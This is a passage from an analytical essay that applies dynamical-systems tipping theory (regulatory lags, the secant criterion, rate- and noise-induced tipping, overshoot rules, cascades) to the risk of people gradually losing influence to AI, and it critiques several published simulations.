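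The 6.6 years also include creating a law from nothing, which legislators do only once. The amending law is a better guide to how long later adjustments take. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, and the law entered into force just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. During the negotiations, the European Parliament added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, about a year after the original proposal.

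A modeller estimating how soon Europe could first respond to a new kind of problem should therefore use six or seven years, plus the time it took to notice the problem. For adjustments to an existing law, one year is more realistic. By the rule above, regulation with a lag of 6.6 years can cope only with problems that take more than 4.6 years to double. With a lag of one year, it can cope with problems that double in as little as about eight months.

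T can also change along the way. The recitals of the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which added 16 months to the wait for the stand-alone duties. The AI Act aims to protect safety, health and fundamental rights, so it is only an example of how fast legislators act. Nobody has measured how long any government takes to respond to a loss of human influence.

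### Gradual lags and the secant criterion

A new rule rarely affects everyone on the same day. High-risk systems on the market before the application date come under the AI Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The effect therefore builds up as companies replace old systems. This gradual lag is much less likely to cause oscillation than a fixed delay.

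In a balancing chain with three equal gradual lags, a loss of influence makes people aware of the problem, awareness leads to rules, and rules reduce the loss. Each variable approaches its new level with relaxation time τ, as in the chain model. The chain can sustain an oscillation only if its correction arrives half a cycle late, when it pushes in the same direction as the swing. Half a cycle is 180°, so each of the three links has to contribute 60°. A gradual lag that delays a swing by 60° also halves its size, so three links reduce it to an eighth. The swing can therefore persist only if the couplings multiply it by 8.

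This is the *secant criterion*. For a balancing chain of n links, it guarantees stability as long as the size of the loop gain satisfies

$$|g| < \left(\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)}\right)^n$$

The limit is 8 for three links, 4 for four and about 1.65 for ten. A chain of two links never sustains an oscillation, however strong it is. Sontag's *A notion of passivity gain and a generalization of the "secant condition"* compares the criterion with the small-gain theorem, whose limit is 1 for any number of links. The criterion's limit is higher because it accounts for timing as well as size.

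If all the lags are equal, a chain that exceeds the limit does oscillate, through a Hopf bifurcation that needs no fixed delay. Unequal lags make the chain safer. For three links, the exact condition for stability is

$$1+|g| < (\tau_1+\tau_2+\tau_3)\left(\frac{1}{\tau_1}+\frac{1}{\tau_2}+\frac{1}{\tau_3}\right)$$

With equal lags the limit is again 8, but it rises to about 24 if one variable takes ten times as long to respond as the other two. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) applies the secant criterion to ecosystems in which each species helps the next and the last one harms the first.

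Replacing gradual lags with a fixed delay instead lowers the limit on loop gain. If one link keeps its gradual lag τ and a fixed delay of 2τ replaces the other two, the average wait is the same, but the limit falls from 8 to about 1.5. This happens because a fixed delay passes on each swing at full size, whereas gradual lags smooth it out. A modeller who knows only that regulators take four years on average therefore can't tell whether a strong response would cause oscillation, because that also depends on whether part of the response arrives early.

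The criterion also covers only small disturbances, and as in the saturating model, these don't show how the system responds to a large one. *A Passivity-Based Stability Criterion for a Class of Interconnected Systems* (Arcak and Sontag, 2007) gives an example with three equal lags and a gain of 7.5 at the equilibrium. This system meets the criterion and small disturbances die out, but when the simulation starts with all three variables 20% above the equilibrium, it enters a permanent cycle. *A passivity-based approach to stability of spatially distributed systems* remarks that this possibility "appears not to be generally appreciated". To rule it out, a modeller needs a limit on the steepness of each response that holds at every level of the variables, and the product of those limits has to satisfy the criterion.

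### A simulation of concentrated power

The 2026 post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* describes a simulation in which AI companies gain power while society reacts late. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its ban on text written with language models, but the simulation is still worth checking because it includes explicit lags.

In the simulation, public awareness lags visible unemployment by 1.5 years, and policy lags awareness by 2.5 years. The total of four years is the T used in the examples above, so a response proportional to the problem could stabilise it only if the problem took more than 2.8 years to double. The policy lag looks optimistic, because the two historical cases the post cites for it took four years (the EU's data protection law) and six years (the American Sherman Act). With those figures, the total delay would be 5.5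 to 7.5 years, and the shortest manageable doubling time would be 3.8 to 5.2 years.

Companies' power may or may not double faster than that. The post takes AI's rate of improvement from METR's March 2025 finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. But neither figure measures how fast power doubles, because a company whose AI can do tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily have twice as much influence.

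The result may depend less on the lags than on "elite capture", the share of a policy's effect that companies remove through lobbying and weak enforcement. The simulation calculates the net reaction by multiplying the strength of policy by 1 minus this share. In every scenario, the net reaction is below 8% by the time of the crisis. If full-strength policy corrected the problem at a rate of 0.25 a year, a net reaction of 8% would correct it at 0.02 a year, which could hold back only a problem that took more than 35 years to double. Basing policy on up-to-date figures wouldn't change that. A delay might still matter indirectly, by giving companies time to win over legislators before the rules arrive. Running the simulation without lags and then without capture would separate the two effects, but the post gives results only for three speeds of job displacement. It also says that the net reaction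 can turn negative, but the formula allows this only if capture exceeds 100%.

The simulation's "crisis threshold" is the point at which AI companies hold 60% of power, which happens around 2031, 2038 or 2041 depending on the scenario. The author calls the 60% "a modeling choice, not a derived quantity". Nothing in the model's description changes at 60%, so these dates don't show when the process becomes self-sustaining. The author also expects that the timelines could be off by three to five years, which is a large error for a model whose "intervention window" closes around 2027.

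### A collapse scenario with several changes at once

Cattani (2026), in *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition*, uses a general form of the Lotka–Volterra predator-prey equations. Three of the model's five variables (complexity, informational entropy and pressure) make society less stable, while the other two (resilience and legitimacy) make it more stable. An index combines all five, and Cattani calls society unstable once the index exceeds 0.25, another chosen threshold. One theorem covers a single correcting influence that acts late, and it gives the same limit as above, a critical delay of 1.57 divided by the correction rate.

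Cattani illustrates the model with four scenarios and concludes that delays determine whether stabilising feedback arrives in time, but no two scenarios differ only in their delay. The delays are 1, 8, 8 and 10, and the couplings change in each scenario. In the collapse scenario, Cattani strengthens the harmful couplings, weakens the helpful ones and lengthens the delay.

The loop gains suggest a simpler explanation. Complexity, entropy and pressure form three reinforcing loops, all of which pass through complexity, so their gains add. The table shows the sum for each scenario, assuming that resilience and legitimacy stay fixed and that the self-limitation rates the paper lists for the first scenario apply to all four.

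| Scenario | Delay | Sum of loop gains | What the index does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable adaptation | 1 | 0.36 | falls to −0.40 |
| Delayed oscillations | 8 | 0.73 | swings, with a peak of 0.23 |
| Threshold crossing | 8 | 1.62 | passes 0.25 at about time 33 |
| Collapse | 10 | 4.93 | passes 0.25 before time 10 |

The index passes 0.25 only in the scenarios where the sum is above 1. A delay doesn't change the threshold of 1, because the loss is constant there and old figures match current ones. Above the threshold, delays in a reinforcing loop slow the runaway. For example, a variable with a feedback gain of 1.2 doubles every 3.5 relaxation times if the feedback is immediate, but only every 19 if the feedback arrives four relaxation times late.

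The timing is also evidence against delay as the cause of the collapse. Every interaction has a delay of 10, and all variables are constant before the simulation starts, so until time 10 each variable responds only to the starting values of the others. The index has already reached 0.45 by then, before any late correction could have gone wrong. It later levels off at exactly 5.000, the value it would have if the three harmful variables were all 5 and the other two were zero. With the listed rates, all three would still be growing at that level, so the program may include a cap that isn't in the equations.

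A deeper problem is that the model has no balancing loop between different variables. Pressure and resilience reduce each other, which makes a reinforcing loop, and every other loop between variables is also reinforcing because it has an even number of negative links. Cattani attributes the oscillations in the second scenario to resilience reacting late to rising pressure and then bringing it down, but in the equations rising pressure only lowers resilience. In this model, a delay can start a growing oscillation only if it acts on the terms by which each variable limits itself.

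Cattani adds those terms only for the numerical scenarios. Without them, at any equilibrium where all five variables are above zero, the growth rates of small disturbances add up to zero. The rates can't all be negative, so no such equilibrium is stable, even without a delay. To represent late regulation, the model would need a positive link from pressure to resilience, with a delay that the modeller can change without changing any coupling.

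## Adding fast change and random shocks

Late regulation can destabilise an equilibrium that would otherwise be stable. A society can also tip while its safe equilibrium remains stable, either because conditions change faster than it can adjust or because random shocks push it past the unstable equilibrium. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls these *rate-induced* and *noise-induced* tipping, and distinguishes them from *bifurcation-induced* tipping, such as the jump at a fold.

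### When the safe state moves too fast

The standard example of rate-induced tipping comes from the same paper:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x+\lambda)^2 - \mu, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = r$$

Here λ describes the environment, r is the speed at which it changes, and μ is a positive constant. If λ is fixed, there is a stable equilibrium at x = −λ − √μ and an unstable one at x = −λ + √μ. If x starts above the unstable equilibrium, it grows without limit. As λ rises, both equilibria fall by the same amount. A bifurcation diagram against λ would show a stable equilibrium at every value of λ.

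To find out whether x can keep up, measure it in a frame that moves with the environment, y = x + λ. The rate of change of y is that of x plus r, so

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2 - (\mu - r)$$

The equilibria in this frame are at y = ±√(μ − r). With μ = 0.25 and no drift, they are at −0.5 and 0.5. At r = 0.15 they are at −0.32 and 0.32, so x trails its safe state by 0.18 and is closer to the unstable one. The two equilibria meet at r = 0.25, the *critical rate*, above which x can't keep up with its safe state. At r = 0.30, a system that starts in its safe state runs away after about 12 time units.

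In the moving frame, this is an ordinary fold with r as the parameter. Ashwin and colleagues warn against confusing it with bifurcation-induced tipping, because r stays constant throughout the run. The equilibrium still exists, but the system can no longer follow it.

### Institutions that fall behind

In this model, x could stand for the rules and skills of institutions, and λ for the world they have to deal with. Institutions then adapt at a speed of μ − y², which is zero at rest, rises as they fall behind, and peaks at μ when y = 0. If they fall further behind, they adapt more slowly, and past the unstable equilibrium they move the wrong way. A labour inspectorate might behave like this. A few new kinds of automated management make its staff work faster, but too many at once give them more cases than they can handle, until experienced inspectors leave. On this reading, μ is the institution's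 top speed, and rate-induced tipping happens when the world changes faster than that for long enough.

This interpretation depends on institutions having a top speed at which they can adapt. If they always adapted in proportion to how far behind they were, they would trail by a constant distance at any rate of change, and no rate would be critical. Ashwin and colleagues also study such a linear model, and they have to add a "tipping radius", a distance at which they count the system as tipped.

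The example also assumes that λ rises at the same rate whatever institutions do. In the disempowerment argument, firms might adopt AI faster when the rules are out of date, so r would grow with the lag and the true critical rate would be lower. μ may not stay constant either, since AI could raise it by helping officials draft rules, or lower it by replacing the people who know how to change them.

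Finally, real changes end. Suppose λ rises at a steady rate by a fixed total and then stops. With μ = 0.25, the critical rate depends on the total:

| Total rise in λ | Rate above which the system tips |
|---|---|
| up to 1 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.30 |
| no end | 0.25 |

A rise of less than 1 is safe even if it happens instantly, because the unstable equilibrium does not move past the system's old resting state. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general test. If the old resting state is on the tipping side of the boundary that will separate safety from tipping once the change is complete, some sufficiently fast version of the change will cause tipping. The test doesn't require simulating the change, but it doesn't give the critical rate.

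The saturating model passes this test for any rise in pressure that stops below the threshold for a. Its resting loss rises with the pressure, and the loss x approaches the new resting level from below. The unstable equilibrium is always above that level, so x never crosses it. A rapid rise in pressure to 0.15 at k = 1.8 therefore ends in the same safe state as a slow one. Ritchie and colleagues get rate-induced tipping from a fold by tilting the diagram, so that a change in the forcing shifts the safe state and the boundary far enough to put the old safe state on the wrong side of the new boundary.

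A modeller who believes that speed matters has to add it to the saturating model explicitly. For example, suppose people also lose influence at a steady rate r because the environment changes and institutions don't adapt. This rate adds to the pressure a. With k = 1.8, society then tips when a + r exceeds 0.154, so at a = 0.10 it can absorb an r of up to 0.054 per relaxation time.

Rate-induced tipping can also happen in a system with only one resting state. Ashwin and colleagues give an example with one fast and one slow variable, whose only equilibrium attracts every starting point. If conditions drift too quickly, the fast variable still moves rapidly away from that equilibrium. A related model describes the "compost bomb", in which peat soil heats itself as it decomposes. Similarly, a society that would always recover eventually could still suffer a severe temporary loss.

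### How long until random shocks cause tipping

Elections, recessions, scandals and strikes push a society about even when nothing is drifting. The simplest way to include them is to add random noise of strength σ to the equation for y. Let m = μ − r be the margin that the drift leaves. The model behaves like a marble in a bowl, with a well at y = −√m and a rim at y = √m. The height of any point is

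$$V(y) = m\,y - \tfrac{1}{3}y^3$$

so the rim is 4m^1.5/3 above the bottom of the well. Small shocks mostly cancel out, but sooner or later enough of them push the same way to carry the marble over the rim.

Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the formula for the average waiting time. The argument behind its exponential part divides time into long intervals and treats each as an attempt with a small probability p of success, which takes 1/p attempts on average. That probability falls exponentially as the rim gets higher compared with the noise. The curvature of the bowl at the bottom and at the rim sets the remaining factor:

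$$T \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{V''(\text{well})\,|V''(\text{rim})|}}\; e^{\,2\Delta V/\sigma^2}$$

Here ΔV is the height of the rim above the well. Both curvatures have size 2√m, which gives

$$T \approx \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{m}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{8\,m^{1.5}}{3\,\sigma^2}\right)$$

With μ = 0.25, σ = 0.2 and no drift, the exponent is 8.3 and the average wait is about 26,000 time units. A drift well below the critical rate shortens it enormously:

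| Drift r | Margin m | Average time to tipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 26,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2,700 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 390 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 80 |

The last figure is rough, because the formula assumes that the rim is high compared with the noise, and at m = 0.10 the exponent is only 2.1. Berglund also gives an exact integral for models with one variable, which yields about 94 time units for that case and about 27,000 without drift. The formula's estimates are therefore about 13% too low at the small margin and 4% too low at the large one.

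Waiting times vary widely around the average. When tipping is rare, they follow an exponential distribution, as in radioactive decay, so a long quiet period doesn't mean that tipping is due soon or that the danger has passed. The chance of tipping within 100 time units is about 0.4% without drift and about 65% with a drift of 0.15, which is three fifths of the critical rate.

Errors in estimating the noise matter at least as much. If σ is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the wait without drift falls from 26,000 to about 255, and if σ is 0.1 it rises to about 2 × 10¹⁵. A researcher who can't measure the size of ordinary shocks to within a factor of two can't say whether noise-induced tipping is likely or practically impossible. The formula also assumes that shocks are independent over time and not unusually prone to extremes. Political crises tend to cluster, so the real wait could be shorter.

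The same happens in the saturating model, where the threshold for the pressure is 0.154. With k = 1.8 and σ = 0.05, the average wait before tipping is about 54,000 relaxation times at a pressure of 0.12, but a couple of hundred at 0.14. Across a wide range of pressures below the threshold, a society exposed to shocks is likely to tip within a period that people care about. Neither rate-induced nor noise-induced tipping requires any change in the stability of the equilibrium, so early-warning signals based on such a change may fail.

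### Crossing a threshold without tipping

Conversely, a parameter can cross its threshold and return before the system has had time to leave its original state. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017) worked out how far and for how long a parameter can exceed the threshold without tipping the system, in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*.

Their rule can be derived from the moving-frame equation. Let the drift exceed its critical rate for a while, with the excess following a parabola that peaks at R:

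$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2 + R - c\,t^2$$

The path that only just fails to escape is a straight line, y = √c t. Substituting it gives √c = R. The excess is positive between t = −√(R/c) and t = √(R/c), so the time above the critical rate is 2√(R/c), which equals 2/√R. The system is therefore safe if

$$R\,t_e^2 \le 4$$

where t_e is the time spent above the threshold. With μ = 0.25, a drift that peaks at 0.29 can stay above 0.25 for up to ten time units. If the excess is four times as large, the permitted time is half as long.

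The same rule holds near any fold, with a different constant, as long as the parameter changes slowly and the excess is small. For the pressure in the saturating model, the constant is about 5 at k = 1.8 and about 2.2 at k = 2.5, so stronger reinforcement shortens the time the pressure can stay above its threshold. At k = 1.8, the pressure can exceed its threshold by about 0.05 for ten relaxation times, or by about 0.012 for twenty.

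The outcome also depends on where the pressure settles afterwards. Suppose the pressure rises from zero to 0.204, spends ten relaxation times above the threshold and then falls. The loss reaches about 0.67. If the pressure settles at 0.10, the loss shrinks again because it is below the unstable equilibrium, which is at 0.77. If the pressure settles at 0.12, still well below the threshold, the unstable equilibrium is at 0.62 and society tips.

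Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber illustrate the rule with a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. In the model, the monsoon shuts down if the land and air reflect more than about 53% of sunlight for long enough, compared with about 47% now. The reflected share can exceed the threshold by half a percentage point for about 30 years without causing a shutdown, but by two percentage points for only about 15 years.

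Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied the rule to four parts of the climate system. One is the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. In their model, it collapses if warming stays above 4°C. They compared two scenarios in which warming eventually settles at 1.5°C. When warming exceeded the threshold by 1°C and took about 3,500 years to settle, the flow fell from 9 to 2 million cubic metres a second and stayed low. When warming exceeded the threshold by 2°C but settled within 1,150 years, the flow weakened and then recovered.

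Their version of the rule uses quantities that researchers might be able to measure. Let χ be the excess divided by the distance between the threshold and the final level, and let τ be the system's recovery time at that final level. The system should be safe if

$$\chi < 16\,\frac{\tau^2}{t_e^2}$$

A slow system can therefore stay above its threshold much longer than a fast one without tipping. In the paper's models, the ice cap and the ocean circulation can survive centuries above their thresholds, while the Amazon forest and the monsoon can survive only decades or years. The rule is approximate even in a simple model. In the saturating model with k = 1.8, the recovery time at a pressure of 0.10 implies a constant of 2.9 instead of 5, so an official who used that estimate would be too cautious.

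*Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that, for large excesses, the permitted time falls more steeply than the square-root rule implies, in some cases almost in proportion to the excess. With noise, there is no sharp boundary between safe and unsafe overshoots. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber show that random disturbances can cause tipping even if the parameter never reaches its threshold, and that time spent just below the threshold also adds to the risk.

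Readers could misinterpret these results as a reason to delay action. Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) reports that Steven Lade, a resilience researcher, had the same worry about the climate result. The danger is greater for disempowerment, because a safe overshoot requires people to bring the pressure down quickly, and the model describes people losing the ability to do that. If that ability shrinks while the pressure is above its threshold, the formula overstates the time available.

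A fast reversal can be harmful. Ritchie and colleagues (2023) describe *return tipping*, in which a slow return to the old conditions is safe but a rapid one makes the system tip. In some of their models, the same peak is safe at a low speed, causes tipping at a higher speed, and is safe again at a very high speed because the system barely has time to react. A government that abruptly withdrew AI from offices with no trained staff left might face a similar problem, though nobody has modelled that case.

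### Three runs that identify the cause

When a simulation tips, its graph rarely shows why. Three further runs, each changing one thing about the original, usually do.

- *Freeze the parameter.* Hold it at the most extreme value it reached and start from the safe equilibrium for that value. If no safe equilibrium exists, the parameter has crossed its threshold.
- *Slow the ramp.* Let the parameter cover the same path at a tenth of the speed.
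- *Switch off the noise.* Keep the original path and speed.

| Cause of the original tipping | Parameter frozen | Ramp slowed | Noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter crossed its threshold | tips | tips | tips |
| Change was too fast | safe | safe | tips |
| Noise alone | tips | tips | safe |
| Fast change and noise together | safe | safe | safe |

The last row is easy to misread because removing either cause appears to solve the problem. The standard example with μ = 0.25, r = 0.15 and σ = 0.2 belongs in this row and tips after about 94 time units on average. The wait rises to about 26,000 if λ is frozen and about 13,000 if the ramp is slowed to 0.015. Without noise, the system never tips. Hastings and colleagues expect real cases of tipping to combine features of several mechanisms, so this row may be the most common in practice.

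With noise, a single run proves little, so each version needs many runs with different random numbers. In the example, a ramp lasting 100 time units tips in about 65% of runs, and a slowed ramp lasting 1,000 tips in about 7%. Tipping in the slowed runs doesn't mean that the change is still too fast, because the longer ramp gives the shocks ten times as many chances to cause it.

Freezing the parameter and slowing the ramp can give different results. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* studied models with many interacting species, in which slowing a parameter's drift did not always prevent tipping. The researchers had to reduce the drift practically to zero to avoid it. Someone who only slowed the ramp in such a model would wrongly conclude that the parameter had crossed its threshold, and only a run with the parameter frozen would show that the safe equilibrium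 still existed. Slowing the ramp can also cause tipping if the original run avoided it only because the parameter spent so little time above the threshold.

Ashwin and colleagues demonstrate each pure case in one simple climate model, in which ice reflects sunlight and so keeps the planet cold. When they slowly reduced incoming sunlight, the warm state eventually disappeared. When they fixed every parameter and added noise, the temperature wandered near the warm state and then fell. Finally, they moved the parameters that govern reflection between two sets of values, with a safe equilibrium existing throughout. The temperature recovered when the rate of change was 0.18 a year but ran away when it was 0.19.

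A critical rate is this sharp only if the system starts and ends at rest. Hastings and colleagues explain that if the system is moving in a regular or chaotic cycle, the outcome also depends on when the change begins. Tipping then becomes more or less likely over a range of rates, and a faster change can be safer than a slower one. An economy with business cycles might be such a system.

### How far the human applications go

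Among human systems, the best evidence comes from an electricity grid. Ritchie and colleagues describe how England came close to a blackout after a football semi-final in 1990. The grid's operators had prepared for high demand after the match but not for extra time and penalties. When viewers left their televisions, demand rose too quickly for the operators to react. They argue that the limiting factor was the speed of the rise rather than its peak.

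They also simulated a simple grid in which demand never exceeded the level it could supply. A slow rise in demand caused no trouble, but a fast one caused a blackout unless demand fell again soon enough. The model is more than an analogy, because its equations describe how voltage responds to load, and engineers can measure both. But it is still conceptual, and they claim only qualitative conclusions from it. And although people cause the demand, the tipping occurs in the voltage, so we can learn little from the model about how a ministry or a newspaper would respond to rapid change.

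*Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* (2025) models people who learn from one another to reduce emissions, and a climate that tips above a critical temperature. Of the social parameters, the speed of learning had the greatest effect on whether tipping could be avoided, and it also changed how long tipping took. This supports the general idea of a race between social adaptation and a physical process. However, the climate is again the part that tips, and the result comes from simulations, not observed societies.

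Applications to institutions are looser. *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023) suggests that cities and firms that adapt too slowly to new technology may decline, and that faster swings in public opinion could trigger a transition in a political system that tracks it. WTW's *The potential for rate induced climate tipping points in insurance markets* (2023) applies the idea to insurance and offers inflation as a recent example of fast change. Both describe plausible mechanisms, but a firm that loses to a quicker rival need not have a critical rate, since its losses might grow gradually with the rival's speed.

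Writers on AI make a similar argument without the mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate of the AI research loop appeared earlier, think that regulators, courts and democratic procedures might lag behind a rapid acceleration. They also find it plausible that adjustment costs rise with speed, as some economists believe happened when Chinese imports disrupted American labour markets. Higher costs alone aren't tipping. They come closer to describing tipping when they suggest that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which the elites could use to capture institutions. If the capture outlasted the surge, a brief change would have caused a self-sustaining loss, but they give no equation for this.

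The idea that institutions trail technology is much older than the theory of rate-induced tipping. *What Capital After Labor?* (2026) summarises a tradition in economics that sees a mismatch between fast technology and slow institutions in every technological revolution. In that account, the mismatch grows until a structural crisis forces people to rebuild their institutions. In the standard example, x keeps falling behind and no rebuilding follows. A historian could accept that institutions always lag but reject the model's conclusion because past crises ended in reconstruction.

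None of these works estimates a critical rate for an institution. An estimate would require measuring the fastest the institution can adapt, in the same units as the change it faces. The 6.6 years between the AI Act's proposal and the date its main duties apply is a lag, and doesn't show how many such changes legislators could handle at once. Eker and colleagues point out that social systems have no single control variable, so it also isn't clear what λ would be. Better evidence would come from comparing similar institutions that went through the same total change at different speeds. The comparison would support a critical rate if those that changed slowly coped and those that changed quickly failed permanently, with a clear break between them. A gradual rise in damage with speed would count against one.

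## Coupling subsystems that can each tip

When one subsystem, such as an institution, tips, it may help to tip others. This is called a *tipping cascade*. Ecologists' simplest example is a chain of lakes joined by a stream. Once the first lake turns cloudy, the next may follow at a level of local pollution that it could otherwise have withstood.

Klose, Karle and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, worked out how such systems behave when every subsystem follows the same equation:

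$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + c$$

Here x can stand for the influence people have lost in one sector, measured from the midpoint between two resting states, and c for the outside pressure on that sector. With no pressure, the resting states are x = −1, where people keep most of their influence, and x = 1, where they have lost most of it. The lower state disappears in a fold at c = 0.385, where x jumps from −0.58 to 1.15.

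Now let the first subsystem act on a second one, with d as the coupling coefficient:

$$\frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_2 - x_2^3 + c_2 + d\,x_1$$

The second subsystem tips when c₂ + dx₁ exceeds 0.385. Suppose c₂ = 0.2, about half the threshold. While the first subsystem is intact, x₁ is negative, which makes the second safer. Once the first has tipped, x₁ is 1.15, so the second tips too if 1.15d exceeds the remaining margin of 0.185, which means d > 0.16. *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (2019) has a similar rule for a second element under no pressure of its own, where the critical coefficient is the threshold divided by the size of the first element's jump.

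### Why the loop gain misses this

The second subsystem has no effect on the first, so the loop gain between them is zero. Each can tip because it has its own reinforcing loop, and the collapse of the first can cause the collapse of the second without any feedback between them.

Experiments with small disturbances wouldn't reveal the danger either. With d = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.2, the second subsystem recovers from a small disturbance in about 0.6 time units just before the first one tips, almost as fast as with no pressure (0.5). The coupling strength, measured by lasting changes, is only 0.12. Multiplying that by the first subsystem's jump of 1.73 gives a predicted rise in x₂ of 0.2, but x₂ rises by 2.1 because the jump pushes the second subsystem past its fold.

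If the coupling runs both ways, the loop gain reaches 1 when the first subsystem tips, but this doesn't show whether the second will follow. With d = 0.2 in each direction, the second subsystem stays intact at c₂ = 0.1 and tips at c₂ = 0.25, yet the loop gain reaches 1 in both cases.

Modellers therefore need to test for cascades separately from loop gain. For each subsystem that could tip, they need to know the size of its jump, the couplings along the path to the next subsystem, and how much more pressure the next subsystem can take before it tips. If that margin is small, a cascade can happen even when the loop gain is low. Checking only for thresholds isn't enough either, because the chain model runs away if its gain exceeds 1, even though none of its three sectors has a threshold of its own.

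### Three cascades and the time they leave

*What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* (Klose, Wunderling and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three patterns, which differ in how close the second subsystem already is to its threshold. The table shows each pattern in the one-way model with d = 0.2 and a slowly rising pressure c₁ on the first subsystem.

| Pattern | c₂ | Second subsystem's recovery time just before the first tips | What the second does next |
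|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase | 0.14 | 0.5 | waits, and tips only if c₁ rises from 0.385 to 0.61 |
| Domino | 0.20 | 0.6 | tips without any further pressure |
| Joint | 0.48 | 2.5 | starts to tip when the first has made 6% of its jump |

(In the last row, c₂ can exceed 0.385 because the intact first subsystem takes off 0.12.)

In a *two-phase cascade*, there is a pause in which people can save the second subsystem by stopping the rise in c₁. They can also measure how close a system is to a fold, because near a fold it recovers more slowly, its fluctuations become larger, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. The second subsystem shows no such trend before the first one tips, but afterwards its recovery time rises from 0.5 to 3.1. This rise is hard to use as an alarm because Klose and colleagues found no size of step that separates cases where the second subsystem will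 tip from cases where it won't.

A *domino cascade* has no such pause. The first subsystem shows the usual warning signs, but the second shows no rising trend. In the table, the second subsystem's recovery times are 0.5 and 0.6 in the first two patterns, a difference too small to detect in social data. Yet officials could stop only one of these two cascades by holding c₁ steady.

After one sector collapses, it makes more sense to protect the next one directly than to keep working on the cause of the first collapse. In the example, removing c₁ altogether once the first subsystem has tipped only lowers x₁ from 1.15 to 1, and the second subsystem still tips. Lowering c₂ from 0.20 to 0.15 would save the second subsystem. If the first subsystem's jump is treated as instantaneous, there are about five time units in which to do this, because the second moves slowly past its vanished equilibrium.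 Klose and colleagues say that a domino cascade can hardly be stopped once it has begun, but in this example that is true only of measures aimed at the original pressure.

In a *joint cascade*, both subsystems tip at almost the same time. Both recover slowly from disturbances before tipping, which gives more warning, but the second collapse follows the first almost immediately.

These patterns rest on the assumptions that pressure changes slowly, random shocks are weak and both subsystems move at the same speed. Even when one collapse follows another, the order doesn't prove that the first caused the second. Hastings and colleagues describe *quasi-cascading*, in which a common pressure rises and subsystems with different thresholds tip one after another, even if they aren't coupled.

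### Collapses that skip a subsystem: the Arab Spring

*Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2015) uses the same equation and the same one-way coupling. It calls the range of c₂ in which the two shifts coincide the *synchronizing window*. With d = 0.2, the window runs from 0.154 to 0.500, and its width is proportional to d.

They then add a third subsystem, which the second acts on in the same way. If all three are close enough to their thresholds, each collapse causes the next. But the collapse can also *hop* over the middle subsystem. In the two-phase example, where c₂ = 0.14, the second subsystem moves only from −0.99 to −0.66 when the first tips, and stays intact. That shift lowers the third subsystem's threshold from 0.58 to 0.52, so a third subsystem under a pressure of 0.55 tips. In this example, a hop requires the third pressure to lie in a band 0.06 wide, compared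 with about 0.4 for an ordinary cascade, so hops should be rarer.

Brummitt and his co-authors looked for both patterns in the protests that began in Tunisia in December 2010 and spread through the Arab world. They represented the couplings with a Facebook list of the five foreign countries where each country's users had the most friends. The list was from 2012, after most of the protests had begun. It ranks the five countries but doesn't give the strength of each connection, so it can't be used to set a value for d.

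The study also had no direct measure of how close each country was to its threshold. Of the national statistics tested, unemployment best predicted when protests began. Protests began about 3.2 days earlier for each extra percentage point of unemployment, though this estimate is uncertain (standard error 1.6 days, p = 0.06). Food prices and internet use predicted little.

The evidence that protests spread to neighbours is fairly good. Of the 20 countries with protests, 11 bordered one where protests had started earlier, and randomly reshuffled dates rarely produced as many (p = 0.02). The evidence that protests spread along Facebook links is weaker. Fourteen of the 20 had a link from a country that had protested earlier, but chance could easily explain that (p = 0.16). Among the 16 countries in the main network, 10 had such a link (p = 0.06).

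Brummitt and colleagues looked for hops by searching for chains of countries in which the middle one protested last or not at all, and they found ten. In one of these chains, Saudi Arabia was the middle country. Saudis had more Facebook friends in Egypt than in any other country, and Bahrainis had the most in Saudi Arabia. Protests began in Egypt on 25 January 2011, in Bahrain on 14 February and in Saudi Arabia only on 15 March.

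The network contained more such chains than 93.3% of versions with reshuffled dates, just short of the usual 95% standard. Most of the ten chains end in Bahrain, so they aren't independent cases. Heavy telephone traffic between Jordan and Oman suggests a direct link that would rule out two of them. Bahrainis could also have watched Egypt's protests on television, without any Saudi involvement. Hastings and colleagues cite the Arab Spring as an example of hopping without these reservations, but the original paper calls its evidence circumstantial. The data are compatible with the model but don't test its central condition, that a jump multiplied by a coupling exceeds a margin.

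### Speed and the order of events

In the one-way model, the subsystem that collapses first may not have caused the other's collapse, though observers tend to assume it did. With d = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.52, the second subsystem tips when c₁ reaches 0.37, while the first is still intact. The first then tips at 0.385, although the second has no effect on it. If c₁ stops rising at 0.37, only the second tips. Hastings and colleagues call this *indirect tipping* and point out that someone who monitored only the first subsystem would get no warning.

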